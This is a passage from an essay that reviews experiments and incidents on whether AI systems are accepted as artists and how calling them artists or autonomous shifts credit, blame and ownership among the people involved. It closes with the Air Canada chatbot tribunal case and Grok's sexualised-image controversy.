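The argument is still a good one, and the interview illustrates it. Rocket's email proposing the interview came from Allanweird's Gmail account. Schrader typed his questions into a Zoom chat, and Allanweird pasted them into ChatGPT. Unlike a human artist who co-signs a work, Rocket can't speak to a reporter alone, dispute its partner's account or leave unless Allanweird opens the chat window. If the signature misled a buyer, only Allanweird could refund the money.

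The persona is still persuasive. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that such systems invite people to experience their output as coming from an agent, whatever people believe about how the systems work, and that this can obscure who is responsible. Schrader knew exactly how the interview worked but still wrote that it felt like meeting Allanweird's brother.

"Created with ChatGPT" is also flawed, because it would cover anything from a spelling check to a whole manuscript. The software wrote the first draft of the extended manifesto for Allanweird's art movement and, according to its own output, had been told that he would not review it. Readers would learn more from a byline with these details than from either signature.

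### Disclosure and the other people left out

Defenders of the label can reply that naming an AI discloses its role. When the Velvet Sundown appeared with four invented members, listeners would have been better off seeing an AI's name on the profile. A rule that only humans can be credited may even encourage people to hide their use of AI.

But researchers can disclose their use of AI without crediting it as an author. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend that researchers acknowledge a model that made a substantial contribution, not list it as an author, and attach their prompts and the resulting text. IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility* describes a similar proposal by Robert Braun, called CRediT-AI, under which researchers would specify where AI shaped their contributions and keep the responsibility themselves. Detailed statements are a burden, and some people doubt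 they are worth it. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, about a philosophy journal's draft rules, pointed out that nobody expects authors to itemise what their academic advisers contributed.

Defenders can also point out that a human name also hides people who contributed. Hong and colleagues note that artists have long relied on workshops, ghostwriters and other helpers, and that crediting one central author is a convention. If Christie's had listed *Belamy* as a work by Obvious, buyers would still not have learned about Barrat or Goodfellow. Hertzmann's complaint that the AI label deprives designers of credit also applies to most artists' signatures.

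This reply works well for credit but poorly for accountability. A studio painter may take too much of the praise, but someone who objects to the painting knows whom to approach. Hong and colleagues give the example of a manager who approves an email that a secretary wrote. The manager still answers for sending it. When a label names only an AI, the public can't tell from it who is in the manager's position. Sotheby's listing "Ai-Da Robot (Aidan Meller)" largely avoids the problem because it names both the machine and a person who can be asked about it.

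### What the evidence would have to show

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how audiences react, which researchers can test by describing the same events in different ways. Hertzmann expects that people won't call an AI an artist unless they believe it has some inner or social life. If he is right, publicity that claims only that a system makes decisions should convince few people that it is an artist.

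Opponents of the artist label predict that people will give the humans less credit when an AI is described as the artist than when it is described as a tool. The defenders' position depends on readers being able to credit the AI without giving any human less credit. Those who make the accountability argument predict that the artist label will reduce the blame people assign to the promoter or developer. Those who apply the concept of the moral crumple zone add that the person nearest the failure will not be blamed any less. Others regard an AI as the source of a work but not as answerable for it, and their position depends on the label not shifting blame.

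Hertzmann's warning about feelings is also testable. If he is right, people who read that an AI is an artist should attribute more emotion to it, and think it deserves more moral consideration, than people who read that it is a tool. Support for oversight is harder to predict. If the label hides the developers, people should be less inclined to regulate them, but a machine that seems to act by itself might alarm people and make them want stricter rules.

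## Whether the public accepts an AI system as an artist

Calling an AI system an artist may not persuade the public that it is one. Defenders and opponents of the label disagree about whether it is honest, but most of them assume that it does persuade people. *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019) asserted that neither the art world nor the general public broadly accepted AI systems as authors. It argued that a human artist is free to stop making art, while a program built to produce pictures is not. It also suggested that marketing might overcome this resistance, because people had begun to call picture-making programs "artificial intelligence", where they had called older ones "generative", and "intelligence" suggests intention more strongly.

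If audiences don't believe the label, the hopes and fears about it are probably exaggerated. They still have some basis, because someone could refuse to call an AI an artist yet give it some of the credit or blame.

### The robot in the studio

In 2019 almost nobody had asked the public whether an AI system can be an artist. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022) did so with two online experiments in the United States. They recruited 693 people and analysed the answers of the 511 who passed an attention check and did not rush. Participants read a very short story about how a painting came about.

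In each story, the maker was either a person or a robot "equipped with artificial intelligence that can make decisions autonomously". The maker either decided to create a piece of art and splashed paint onto a canvas, or knocked over some jars of paint while tidying the studio. The result looked like an abstract painting in the first experiment and like a fairly realistic local landscape in the second. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the painting was art, that an artist had made it, and that the maker had wanted to make a painting, believed it was making one and made it intentionally.

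People judged the robot's paintings to be art almost as readily as the person's. The difference was small for abstract paintings (Cohen's *d* = 0.33) and could easily be due to chance for landscapes (*d* = 0.09). But people were far less willing to say that an artist had made the robot's paintings (*d* = 1.18 in the first experiment and 1.19 in the second). With a gap that size, a random reader of the story about a person would give a higher rating than a random reader of the robot story about 80% of the time.

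Mikalonytė and Kneer published the average ratings only as a chart, but they also tested each average against 4, the midpoint of the scale. From those tests we can calculate how many standard deviations each average lay from the midpoint. A positive number means the group leaned towards agreeing.

| Maker | "Is art": abstract | "Is art": landscape | "Made by an artist": abstract | "Made by an artist": landscape |
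|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, on purpose | +0.56 | +1.15 | +0.82 | +1.48 |
| Person, by accident | +0.10 | +0.27 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Robot, on purpose | +0.07 | +0.70 | −0.72 | −0.41 |
| Robot, by accident | −0.13 | +0.31 | −1.12 | −1.19 |

The finding that robot paintings count as art comes from averaging ratings of deliberate paintings and spilled paint, but promoters advertise only deliberate paintings. For deliberate abstract paintings, the gap between person and robot was 0.47, a nearly medium effect. For deliberate landscapes, it was 0.27 and not statistically significant, but a study with groups of about 60 people would usually fail to detect a difference of that size. People may well rate a robot's painting slightly lower as art than a person's, but that gap is much smaller than the one between robots and people as artists.

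The robot that set out to paint a landscape came closest to being accepted as an artist. Its average rating was below the midpoint, but not significantly so after Mikalonytė and Kneer corrected for the number of tests they ran. It still scored lower than a person who had only spilled some paint. This may be partly because readers assume that someone tidying an art studio is an artist by profession. A robot has no profession for them to assume, and one good painting may not be enough to make up for that.

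The robot story strongly frames the robot as an autonomous creator, since it mentions no programmer, owner or prompter. Most readers still didn't call the robot an artist. The experiments didn't include a version in which a person uses the robot as a tool, so we can't tell whether the framing made readers somewhat more willing to call the robot an artist.

### Whether intentions explain the gap

Mikalonytė and Kneer suggest that people refuse to call robots artists partly because they don't think robots have artistic intentions. Participants' ratings give this some support. Those who attributed more desire, belief and intention to the maker were more likely to call it an artist, and these attributions were less strongly linked to calling the painting art.

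The story stated that the robot "decides to create a piece of art". Yet when the painting was abstract, readers on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the robot had made it intentionally. This surprised Mikalonytė and Kneer, because people freely attribute beliefs and intentions to robots in studies of moral decisions. Readers seem to have discounted the story's claim, and people may similarly disbelieve a promoter who announces that an AI chose its own theme.

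However, I doubt that intentions are the main explanation. Among people who read about the robot, ratings of intention accounted for only about 15% of the variation in "artist" ratings. In the second experiment, which used a landscape instead of an abstract painting, the differences between person and robot in perceived desire, belief and intention were only about half as large as before. If those differences kept the robot from being seen as an artist, the gap in "artist" ratings should have narrowed too, but it did not. Something else about the robot must matter, perhaps its lack of a life outside the studio.

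The experiments are also dated, since Mikalonytė and Kneer submitted the paper in March 2021, before most people had used an image generator. Because their robot has a body and uses real paint, the study applies more directly to Ai-Da than to Botto or a music generator. It is also odd that the robot produces a realistic landscape by splashing paint.

### A human-like face and a will of its own

Promoters of AI artists often claim both that the system works by itself and that it resembles a person. Tao, Gao and Yuan (2023), in *Boundary crossing*, tested the effects of both claims on 240 people, mostly students in their twenties. Each participant read one of four articles, which presented an AI painting platform as either human-like or not and as either able or unable to create independently. At least one of the human-like versions included a picture of a human figure. Participants then spent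 two minutes looking at one of four paintings, which they knew an AI had made. They rated the painting, the idea of the AI as a real painter, and their willingness to use such a program.

The articles changed how human-like and how autonomous people thought the platform was, but neither quality alone significantly affected whether participants regarded the AI as a painter or how they rated the picture. Tao and colleagues report that the two qualities had a positive effect in combination, and conclude that an AI that is human-like in both appearance and function may come to have a social role. That combination would be useful to promoters, and would fit the way Ai-Da and Tilly Norwood are presented.

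The part of this finding about the title of painter almost certainly rests on an incorrect probability. Tao and colleagues report an *F* of 0.353 for the combined effect, with a probability of 0.043. The *F* statistic compares the variation a factor accounts for with the ordinary variation between individuals, so chance alone produces a value near 1. With 240 people, *F* must reach about 3.9 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and an *F* of 0.353 corresponds to a probability of about 0.55. The other figures in the same table agree with the *F*, so the data give no evidence that the combination made people more inclined to see the AI as a painter.

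The combined effect on how people rated the painting is statistically significant (*F* = 5.388, *p* = 0.021), but the evidence for it is not strong. The effect explains about 2% of the variation in ratings. It is also one of six that Tao and colleagues tested across the two outcomes, and if none of the six were real, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look significant. I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

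The totals in the tables are more informative, and imply that the average participant rated the AI's claim to be a painter at about 3.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost neutral, and the paintings at about 3.4. The two ratings come from different questions, so they are not strictly comparable, but like the American experiments they suggest that people approve of the work more readily than of the maker. Participants who liked their painting more were also more willing to call the AI a painter (a correlation of 0.35). A good picture may therefore improve an AI's reputation more than a description of its autonomy does, provided that viewers know an AI made it.

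### What people assume when nobody tells them

Viewers often don't know whether a picture was made with AI. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI, and asked readers to guess which ones were. The typical participant got 60% right. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed all 11,123 participants' answers, focusing on the 9,152 people who had named a favourite picture and guessed who made it.

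People judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how human each picture looked to people in general and how readily each participant answered "human", Chen and colleagues put the difference at 22.1 percentage points. The difference was about the same whether an AI or a person had made the favourite, and it was positive for all 50 pictures. It was just as large among participants who had seen none of the pictures before, so recognising famous paintings doesn't explain it.

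People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. The blog asked for the favourite last, so people may have picked it from the works they had already marked as human. Chen and colleagues therefore also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, half of them written by ChatGPT, and guessed the author of each poem only after rating it. Each additional point on a seven-point quality scale made a guess of "human" 11.5 percentage points more likely. People rated the AI's poems higher than those of Shakespeare, Dickinson and three other poets, and more often took them for human work. Beliefs about the author could still have affected the ratings, because a reader can form a suspicion about the author while reading.

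The study did not ask participants whether an AI can be an artist, so it bears on the question only indirectly. When a picture has no label identifying its maker, better work mostly leads people to admire a human artist who does not exist, a mistake The Velvet Sundown profited from. This undermines the expectation that the public will accept AI artists once their work is good enough.

Among the participants who disliked AI art most, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed that a person had made it. More than a third of this group therefore picked an AI's work and credited it to a human, so the group's objection to AI art is very unlikely to have been about how the pictures looked.

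Experience may change this, but the evidence is weak. Among the 63 people who called AI art their job or greatest passion, the favourite was only 7.4 points more likely to be judged human, and the margin of error includes zero. This group was very small and self-selected. All the participants were readers of one blog, probably more interested in AI than most people, and the organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious defects.

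### Why the title is harder to win than the praise

In six studies reported in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026) find that art feels authentic when it seems to reveal its maker's mind, including emotions and experiences as well as intentions. On this account, AI art can impress people technically and still feel inauthentic. If so, promoters who advertise only an AI's ability to decide leave out the emotions and experiences that audiences also look for, although claiming that it has feelings would raise questions about its moral status.

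Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, reaches a similar conclusion by studying lay theories, the informal beliefs people absorb from their culture. Dolese argues that most people have inherited from Romanticism the idea that art begins with an individual's spark of insight, which effort turns into an object. When they look at a picture, they try to reconstruct that history. If an AI generated the picture, they can't, and they may feel angry, or uneasy that something so apparently meaningful came from no one. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, but it predicts that describing an AI as a tool should protect a work's value if viewers can see the human choices behind it, while describing the AI as independent removes the human origin they are looking for.

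Dolese compares AI with photography, which critics at first dismissed as mechanical. Photographs became accepted as art once audiences learned to see the photographer's choices of framing and timing in them. But people came to regard the photographer as the artist, not the camera, so the comparison offers limited support for accepting an AI system as one. Dillion and colleagues cite Sol LeWitt's wall drawings, which museum staff and volunteers carry out from his written instructions. People treat these as authentic LeWitts because the idea is his. Someone who writes detailed prompts could claim the same status, with the software in the role of the museum staff.

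A research project at Pegaso University in Italy surveyed a representative sample of over 2,500 Italians. Micalizzi and Epifani (2025) used the survey to develop a 14-item scale of attitudes to computer-made creative work, described in *L'atteggiamento verso i prodotti creativi computazionali*. According to Micalizzi's summary of the project's results, *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions*, people often found AI-generated works technically proficient and aesthetically convincing, but rarely regarded them as fully creative or as the work of an author. Micalizzi connects this to a belief that creativity requires human intention, emotion and experience. The project ran from May 2023 to June 2024, according to Neater's *Artificial Creativity*, when image generators and chatbots were already widely known. Its results match the American results from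 before that period, which is some reason to think that exposure alone does not lead people to accept an AI as an artist.

The Italian project's findings also differ from those of the American experiments on whether AI output can be art. For a smaller part of the project, Micalizzi (2025), in *Artificial Creativity*, interviewed people before and after they listened to two piano pieces, one by a young composer and one by an AI. The interviewees accepted AI output as a cultural product but not as a work of art, which they said needs the author's intention, human imperfection and the recognition of others. Participants in Mikalonytė and Kneer's experiments agreed that the landscape the robot painted deliberately was art. The difference may come from the method. People rating one sentence about a painting in a few seconds may use "art" as in ordinary speech, where it can mean little more than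 a picture of a certain kind. An interviewer who asks what makes something a work of art invites a stricter answer. The interviewees were also few (30 in 2022 and 65 in 2024) and recruited by word of mouth.

### Whether the label pays

The label could still be commercially useful without convincing anybody, if it made people like a work more or pay more for it. But most of the relevant experiments find that people value work less when it is attributed to AI. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people rated the same paintings lower for beauty, profundity and worth when they believed that an AI had made them. Labels had similar effects on music. In the poetry experiment, participants who saw the names of well-known poets on the poems rated them 0.81 points higher on the seven-point scale than participants who read that an AI program had written them. The poets' fame must account for some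 of that gap.

Micalizzi's listening experiment gave less clear results. She told some participants correctly which of two piano pieces was composed by a human and which by an AI, and told others the reverse. In 2022 people tended to prefer whichever piece they thought a human had composed. In 2024 this preference appeared only in part, and misinformed participants gave the higher overall rating to the piece they believed was the AI's. Micalizzi suspects that they sensed a trick and avoided the expected answer.

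None of these studies compares presenting an AI as an autonomous creator with presenting it as an artist's tool. The ideal experiment would show people the same picture, captioned either "made autonomously by an AI" or "made by an artist using AI", and ask how much they liked it and what they would pay. Tao and colleagues came fairly close on liking. They varied how independent the AI was and kept the paintings the same, and greater independence by itself made no significant difference. But neither version of their article featured an artist, and they did not ask about price.

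Research on authenticity suggests that ordinary viewers would respond better to the caption that mentions a human artist, though the advantage may be modest. Dolese cites work in which audiences attributed less creativity and intention to AI-generated pictures even when a person had guided the system or selected the results. Knowing that AI was involved may therefore account for much of the penalty, and the exact wording may not matter much. If so, a promoter loses little by calling the AI an artist and gains whatever attention the claim attracts.

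The auction prices of *Edmond de Belamy* and Ai-Da's portrait of Turing do not contradict this, because an auction does not measure what the public thinks. The price stops rising when the second most eager bidder gives up, so two people are enough to set it. If 998 of the 1,000 people who see a picture in a catalogue consider it worthless, but one would pay $400,000 and another $500,000, it will sell for a little over $400,000. It would sell for the same price if the other 998 adored it but could not afford to bid.

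A high bid also does not show that the bidder accepts the AI as an artist. The buyer of *Belamy* may have wanted to own the first work of its kind, and other collectors may expect to resell to someone with that wish. Collectors could have either motive whether or not they think an AI can be an artist. Successful sales get more coverage than unsold works by supposedly autonomous systems, so the reported prices are not typical. Bidders on the Turing portrait could also have been paying for Meller's involvement, since Sotheby's named him alongside the robot.

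## Who gets credit and money when the AI is called the artist

People who won't call an AI an artist may still give it some credit for a picture, and someone else may then get less. Epstein and colleagues tested this in two experiments modelled on the *Belamy* sale, using participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

### ELIZA and the ghost picture

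The 127 participants in the first experiment read a story about a picture that many people had helped to make. Thousands of people upload photographs to a website, knowing that artists will use them. Timmy, a technologist, writes an image program called ELIZA. Alice, an artist, collaborates with ELIZA, which blends the uploaded photographs of people into a ghostly figure and adds it to a scene from the news. Casey, a curator, picks one of the results and takes it to auction. In one ending, the picture sells for $400,000. In the other, a court cancels the sale for copyright violation and imposes a $400,000 fine.

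Participants rated from 1 to 7 how responsible ELIZA, Alice, Timmy, Casey and the crowd of uploaders were, and divided the award or the fine among the humans. They also rated how smart ELIZA was, how much it had felt what was happening around it, and how much it had anticipated and planned the artwork. Epstein and colleagues combined these last three ratings into one anthropomorphism score. Smartness counted most towards the score and feeling least, so the score mainly reflects perceived agency.

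Participants who scored above the median rated ELIZA's responsibility at 4.75 on average, compared with 3.03 for those below it, a large difference (*d* of about 0.9). The link between scores and responsibility ratings was stronger when the story ended in a fine (a correlation of 0.50) than when it ended in a prize (0.21, which could be due to chance).

The study did not assign participants to see ELIZA as more or less human, so this is only a correlation. Part of it may come from some people ticking high numbers on every question. The high scorers also gave much more responsibility to the people who had uploaded their photographs, and it is hard to see why a cleverer ELIZA would make the uploaders more responsible for the ghost. The high scorers did not rate Alice significantly higher, though, so her share of the total responsibility was smaller.

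### ImageBrush or SARA

In the second experiment, Epstein and colleagues changed the description of the AI and kept the other characters the same. Some of the 320 participants read about ImageBrush, a tool that "executes simple commands" while Alice plans the picture. The others read about SARA, a program that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" while Alice gives only "minor help". The story again ended with a prize or a fine.

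As intended, the description led participants to see SARA as more human-like than ImageBrush (*d* of about 0.3). It also changed their views of the people involved. The table gives the effect sizes implied by the published test statistics, assuming half the participants read each description.

| Who | Responsibility when the AI is SARA, not ImageBrush | Part of the $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | higher (*d* ≈ 0.29) | not an option |
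| Alice, the artist | lower (*d* ≈ 0.38) | smaller (*d* ≈ 0.60) |
| Timmy, the technologist | higher (*d* ≈ 0.35) | larger (*d* ≈ 0.49) |
| Casey, the curator | no clear change | no clear change |
| The uploaders | no clear change | no clear change |

Epstein and colleagues report the wrong p-value for the rise in the AI's responsibility. They give 0.0004, but their *t* statistic of 2.59 corresponds to about 0.005 on a one-sided test. They report the same value for Alice, where it is correct, so it may have been copied by mistake. The finding still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper reports.

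The effects did not differ significantly between the prize and the fine. An artist who presents the AI as the creator would therefore lose some credit when things go well and some blame when they go badly. This symmetry is tentative, because each combination of description and ending had only about 80 people, and a study of that size would usually miss a difference between the two effects smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

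### Dividing the $400,000

Epstein and colleagues published the average sums only as a chart, but they report that Alice received the most, followed by Casey, Timmy and the uploaders. Since the four parties shared $400,000, Alice's average must have been above $100,000. She also had the highest responsibility ratings.

In an invented example, a typical reader of the ImageBrush story gives Alice $180,000, Casey $110,000, Timmy $70,000 and the uploaders $40,000. A reader of the SARA story might move $30,000 from Alice to Timmy, leaving Timmy with $100,000 and Alice with $150,000, still the largest share. The humans together receive $400,000 either way because Epstein and colleagues left the AI out of the division, on the ground that it cannot receive money.

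The responsibility ratings are therefore the better test of whether humans lose out to the machine, since participants could have lowered every human's rating. Instead, Alice's fell by roughly as much as Timmy's rose. Watson worried that human-like language lets powerful people escape accountability, which led Epstein and colleagues to consider that all the humans might lose responsibility. In the experiment, responsibility mostly moved from one human to another. Publicity for the study nonetheless claimed that people who humanise AI want to recognise the AI and "not the people involved". Epstein warned, in MIT Sloan's *Study finds that humanizing artificial intelligence impacts credit and blame* (2020), that such language "can reduce and shift the accountability among humans", but the results support "shift" far better than "reduce".

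These results also contradict one half of Hertzmann's complaint, that the artist label takes credit away from a system's designers. Timmy, the designer, gained credit, while the artist using his software lost it. Epstein made the same point five years later in The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, which quoted his warning that humanising AI systems can "undercut credit to human artists" and increase credit to the technologists behind them.

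If real audiences behave this way, presenting an AI as an autonomous creator makes sense for a software company but not for an artist. Obvious used another group's algorithm, so its slogans would have shifted some of its credit to people like Goodfellow. The collective also did Casey's job of choosing and selling the picture, but the curator's credit hardly changed. OpenAI develops the model whose proofs it publishes, so it can call the model the author and receive the technologist's gain itself.

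Public opinion did not decide who was paid for *Belamy*. Epstein and colleagues suggest that their participants would have given Barrat some of the credit. That is plausible, but Timmy is an imperfect stand-in for Barrat because Timmy wrote software for artists to use, while Barrat had already used his own code to make similar portraits.

The experiment also fixed the sum in advance, but in a real market the label could change the sum. In experiments by C. Blaine Horton Jr., Michael W. White and Sheena Iyengar, described by Columbia Business School, participants valued art 62% lower when it carried an AI label. A fall of that size would cut $400,000 to $152,000, and an artist with a 45% share would get $68,400 instead of $180,000. That loss is far bigger than any plausible change in how people divide the money. But the label said only that AI had made the work, so the figure does not show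 how calling the AI an autonomous creator, rather than a tool, would affect the price.

### What else differed between the stories

The two descriptions differ in how much Alice does as well as in wording. She gathers the photographs, blends them and places the ghost when she uses ImageBrush, but SARA does all of this in the other story. Readers who give Alice less credit for SARA's picture may have noticed that she did less. They may also give Timmy more credit because a program that plans artworks is a greater achievement than one that carries out simple commands.

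The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the *Belamy* publicity than it first seems. Obvious's slogans described a process in which people had done a great deal, and they did not state that the artists had given "minor help". Readers might have inferred this, and the experiment shows what would follow if they did, but not how often they do. Some may not, since Mikalonytė and Kneer's participants doubted even a plain statement about a robot's decision. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask whether the AI's behaviour, the language or both produced their results.

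The sample raises smaller doubts. Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of any public. Of the 596 people who started the second experiment, 175 dropped out, and if one story led more people to quit than the other, the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The paper also reports 320 participants after exclusions, but removing the 81 who failed a check from the 421 who finished leaves 340. However, Epstein and colleagues registered their main hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance result.

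Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. A related survey, described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, asked people how much agency, creativity and authorship they saw in the humans and the AI systems involved in painting a picture and in discovering a vaccine. According to *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), Schecter and Richardson argue that casting AI as the "driver" of a collaboration tends to obscure what people contributed. Their argument is consistent with Alice's loss, but it is not a second measurement of it.

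The experiment's age may matter less than one would expect. Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen ran the same international survey about computer-generated text in 2017/18 and in 2024/25, after ChatGPT became widely known. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that they found only minor change and that people still thought of authorship as human.

### What using an AI costs the user

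Later studies have instead mostly examined how much credit people lose by using AI at all. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested the theory of the credit-blame asymmetry with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Several of the researchers had proposed the theory.

Their participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin wrote the post unaided, with a standard language model, or with a personalised one trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table shows how far the average rating changed, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

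| Country | Credit: standard AI instead of no AI | Credit: personalised instead of standard AI | Blame: standard AI instead of no AI | Blame: personalised instead of standard AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6* | no data | +3.7 |

Singapore lacks figures for unaided writing because a programming error showed those participants information about language models before they gave their ratings.

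The results largely fit the theory. Robin received 12 to 25 fewer points of credit for work done with a standard model than for unaided work. Using the model did not significantly reduce blame anywhere, and in Britain it increased blame. Personalising the model restored most of the lost credit, so that Robin's rating no longer differed significantly from the rating for unaided work, but it made little difference to blame. The Chinese participants were the exception on both counts, though the extra blame they assigned for using the personalised model was no longer significant once Earp and colleagues controlled for experience of AI and attitudes to technology.

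Participants' comments suggest why. A 59-year-old American man wrote that the standard model "did all of the work", while a 48-year-old Singaporean woman pointed out that the personalised one drew on "Robin's own work". People were looking for something of Robin in the text, and they may have found it in Robin's earlier writing, even though Robin put no more effort into the new post.

The effect on credit seems to carry over from blog posts to paintings. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports two studies in which 774 British participants judged identical paintings described as made by hand, with a standard image generator, or with one personalised to the artist. Personalisation raised the artist's credit but did not make the paintings seem more beautiful. Artists whose system has learned from their own pictures would do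 well to mention it, and calling the AI an autonomous creator hides this connection.

Unlike those two studies, Formosa and colleagues asked how much credit the AI deserved. They gave 602 people a story about an author who receives a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The more help the author had, the less authorship and responsibility participants gave the author, and these ratings did not depend on whether the helper was a person or an AI. But for the same amount of help, participants gave an AI less authorship, creatorship and responsibility than they gave a human assistant.

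If an AI replaces a human assistant, it gets less credit than the person would have, and the author gets no more. Some of the credit therefore goes to nobody, much as Porsdam Mann and colleagues predicted when they wrote about achievement gaps. However, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles cite a study in which people gave more credit to creators who had worked with generative AI than to those who had worked with another person.

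Formosa's result also suggests the simplest explanation for Alice's loss. Participants gave the author less credit the more help the author had, and Alice gets much more help in the SARA story than in the ImageBrush story. On that reading, Alice lost out because she did less of the work, and changing only the verb would have made little difference.

### Who should own the picture

Credit also has a legal side, since whoever holds the copyright to a picture can charge for it. For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) held an online exhibition of AI art for 432 Americans. Most participants typed prompts into the image generator DALL-E 3 and submitted their favourite result. Some of them also judged other people's submissions, while a separate group only judged. The makers of the ten best pictures won $25 each. The judges could see every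 prompt and every discarded image, so they knew unusually well what the human had done.

Participants rated how far they agreed that each party was an author of the image, on a seven-point scale with the neutral midpoint set at 0. The average was 0.58 for the artists whose work had trained the model, 0.51 for the person who wrote the prompts, 0.03 for the model itself, and −0.48 for the company that developed it.

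The company's position is surprising because Epstein's participants gave the technologist more credit than they gave the crowd. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers described the people who supplied the images. Epstein's crowd had put photographs on a website for artists to use. Lima and colleagues wrote of "artists whose creations were used for training", and told all participants beforehand that such models learn from human-made pictures. Epstein's technologist, a lone inventor called Timmy, is also easier to like than a company. Who an audience thinks deserves credit depends partly on whether and how promoters describe the humans involved.

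Participants could assign rights to more than one party. More than 60% thought the user should be able to display and copy the image, and about half thought the same of the artists whose work was in the training data. For commercial uses, around 33% chose the company and 19% chose the AI. The public, then, is more willing to consider an AI an author than an owner. Thaler's copyright application likewise named the AI as the author but not the owner. The US Copyright Office is stricter than these participants about users who only write prompts.

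The people who made the pictures gave themselves 0.85 points less authorship than rival makers gave them. Modesty doesn't explain this, because they scored their own pictures 1.7 to 2 points higher out of 10 than other people did, and rated their own creativity and effort higher than others did. Lima and colleagues suggest that the makers may have realised that authorship brings liability as well as benefits. If that is right, some users will be happy to let an AI be called the artist as long as they can keep the money.

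Lima and colleagues described the AI to everyone in much the same way, as something that a person prompts, so their figures cannot show how the results would change if the AI were called the artist. The figures are a useful baseline for an experiment that does call it that.

### An experiment to settle the question

Researchers could test whether the label itself affects who gets credit by separately varying two things that changed together in the SARA story, who chose the scene and who was said to have painted the picture. They would need four versions of the story. In two of them, Alice would choose the scene and the program would follow her plan, and in the other two the program would choose the scene by itself. Within each pair, one version would say that Alice painted the picture with the program, and the other that the program painted it.

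If Alice loses credit whenever the program is the subject of the sentence, even though she made every choice, the wording is the cause. If she loses credit only when the program chooses the scene, readers are responding to the facts, and the danger is false claims about what the AI did. Asking participants afterwards what Alice contributed would show whether the wording made them forget her decisions.

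Participants should also be able to give credit to the AI, to the company behind it or to nobody. Epstein's division of the $400,000 allowed none of these, and ratings on separate scales don't force participants to choose. It would be better to have participants divide 100 points among all the parties, with the option to leave some unassigned. Some participants could divide a real payment between a real artist and a real developer, as Lima and colleagues used real prizes.

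Such a study would need about 800 people to detect a small effect of wording (*d* = 0.2) four times out of five. Testing whether wording matters more when the AI really does choose the scene would take over 3,000, because it means comparing two small effects. A fifth version could name both the machine and the person, as Sotheby's did when it listed "Ai-Da Robot (Aidan Meller)". If Alice kept her credit in that version, promoters could call the AI an artist without reducing the human artist's credit.

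## Who gets blamed when the AI is described as acting on its own

An artist who gives up some credit to an AI might also give up some blame. Epstein and colleagues found no clear difference between prizes and fines in how responsibility moved, although Alice had also done less of the work when the AI was SARA. Opponents of calling AI an artist worry about scapegoating, in which blame moves to the AI from a person or company that shares responsibility for the harm.

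Describing an AI as acting on its own shifts blame away from the company only if people blame the AI more and the company less. Researchers have found the first change several times, but evidence of the second is much harder to find. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating such systems as human, lists distorted responsibility as a major concern. It supports the point mainly with an imagined example, in which people discuss a self-driving car's poor judgment when its makers or operators are responsible for the crash.

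### An airline's chatbot and Grok's apology

Two real incidents look like attempts to shift blame in this way. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but according to the page it linked to, they could not. Moffatt spent $1,630.36 on flights between Vancouver and Toronto and never got a refund, although an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

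Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The adjudicator, Christopher Rivers, wrote in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

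The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's, not the airline's. According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. This argument, which failed, would also have covered a person in a call centre, so it didn't depend on the chatbot acting on its own. The airline never explained what kind of program the chatbot was, and it does not seem to have tried to present it as autonomous.

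The second incident involved pictures, so it is closer to AI art. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X prompted Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world objected. On 1 January the Grok account posted a message beginning "I deeply regret an incident", which many news outlets treated as an apology.

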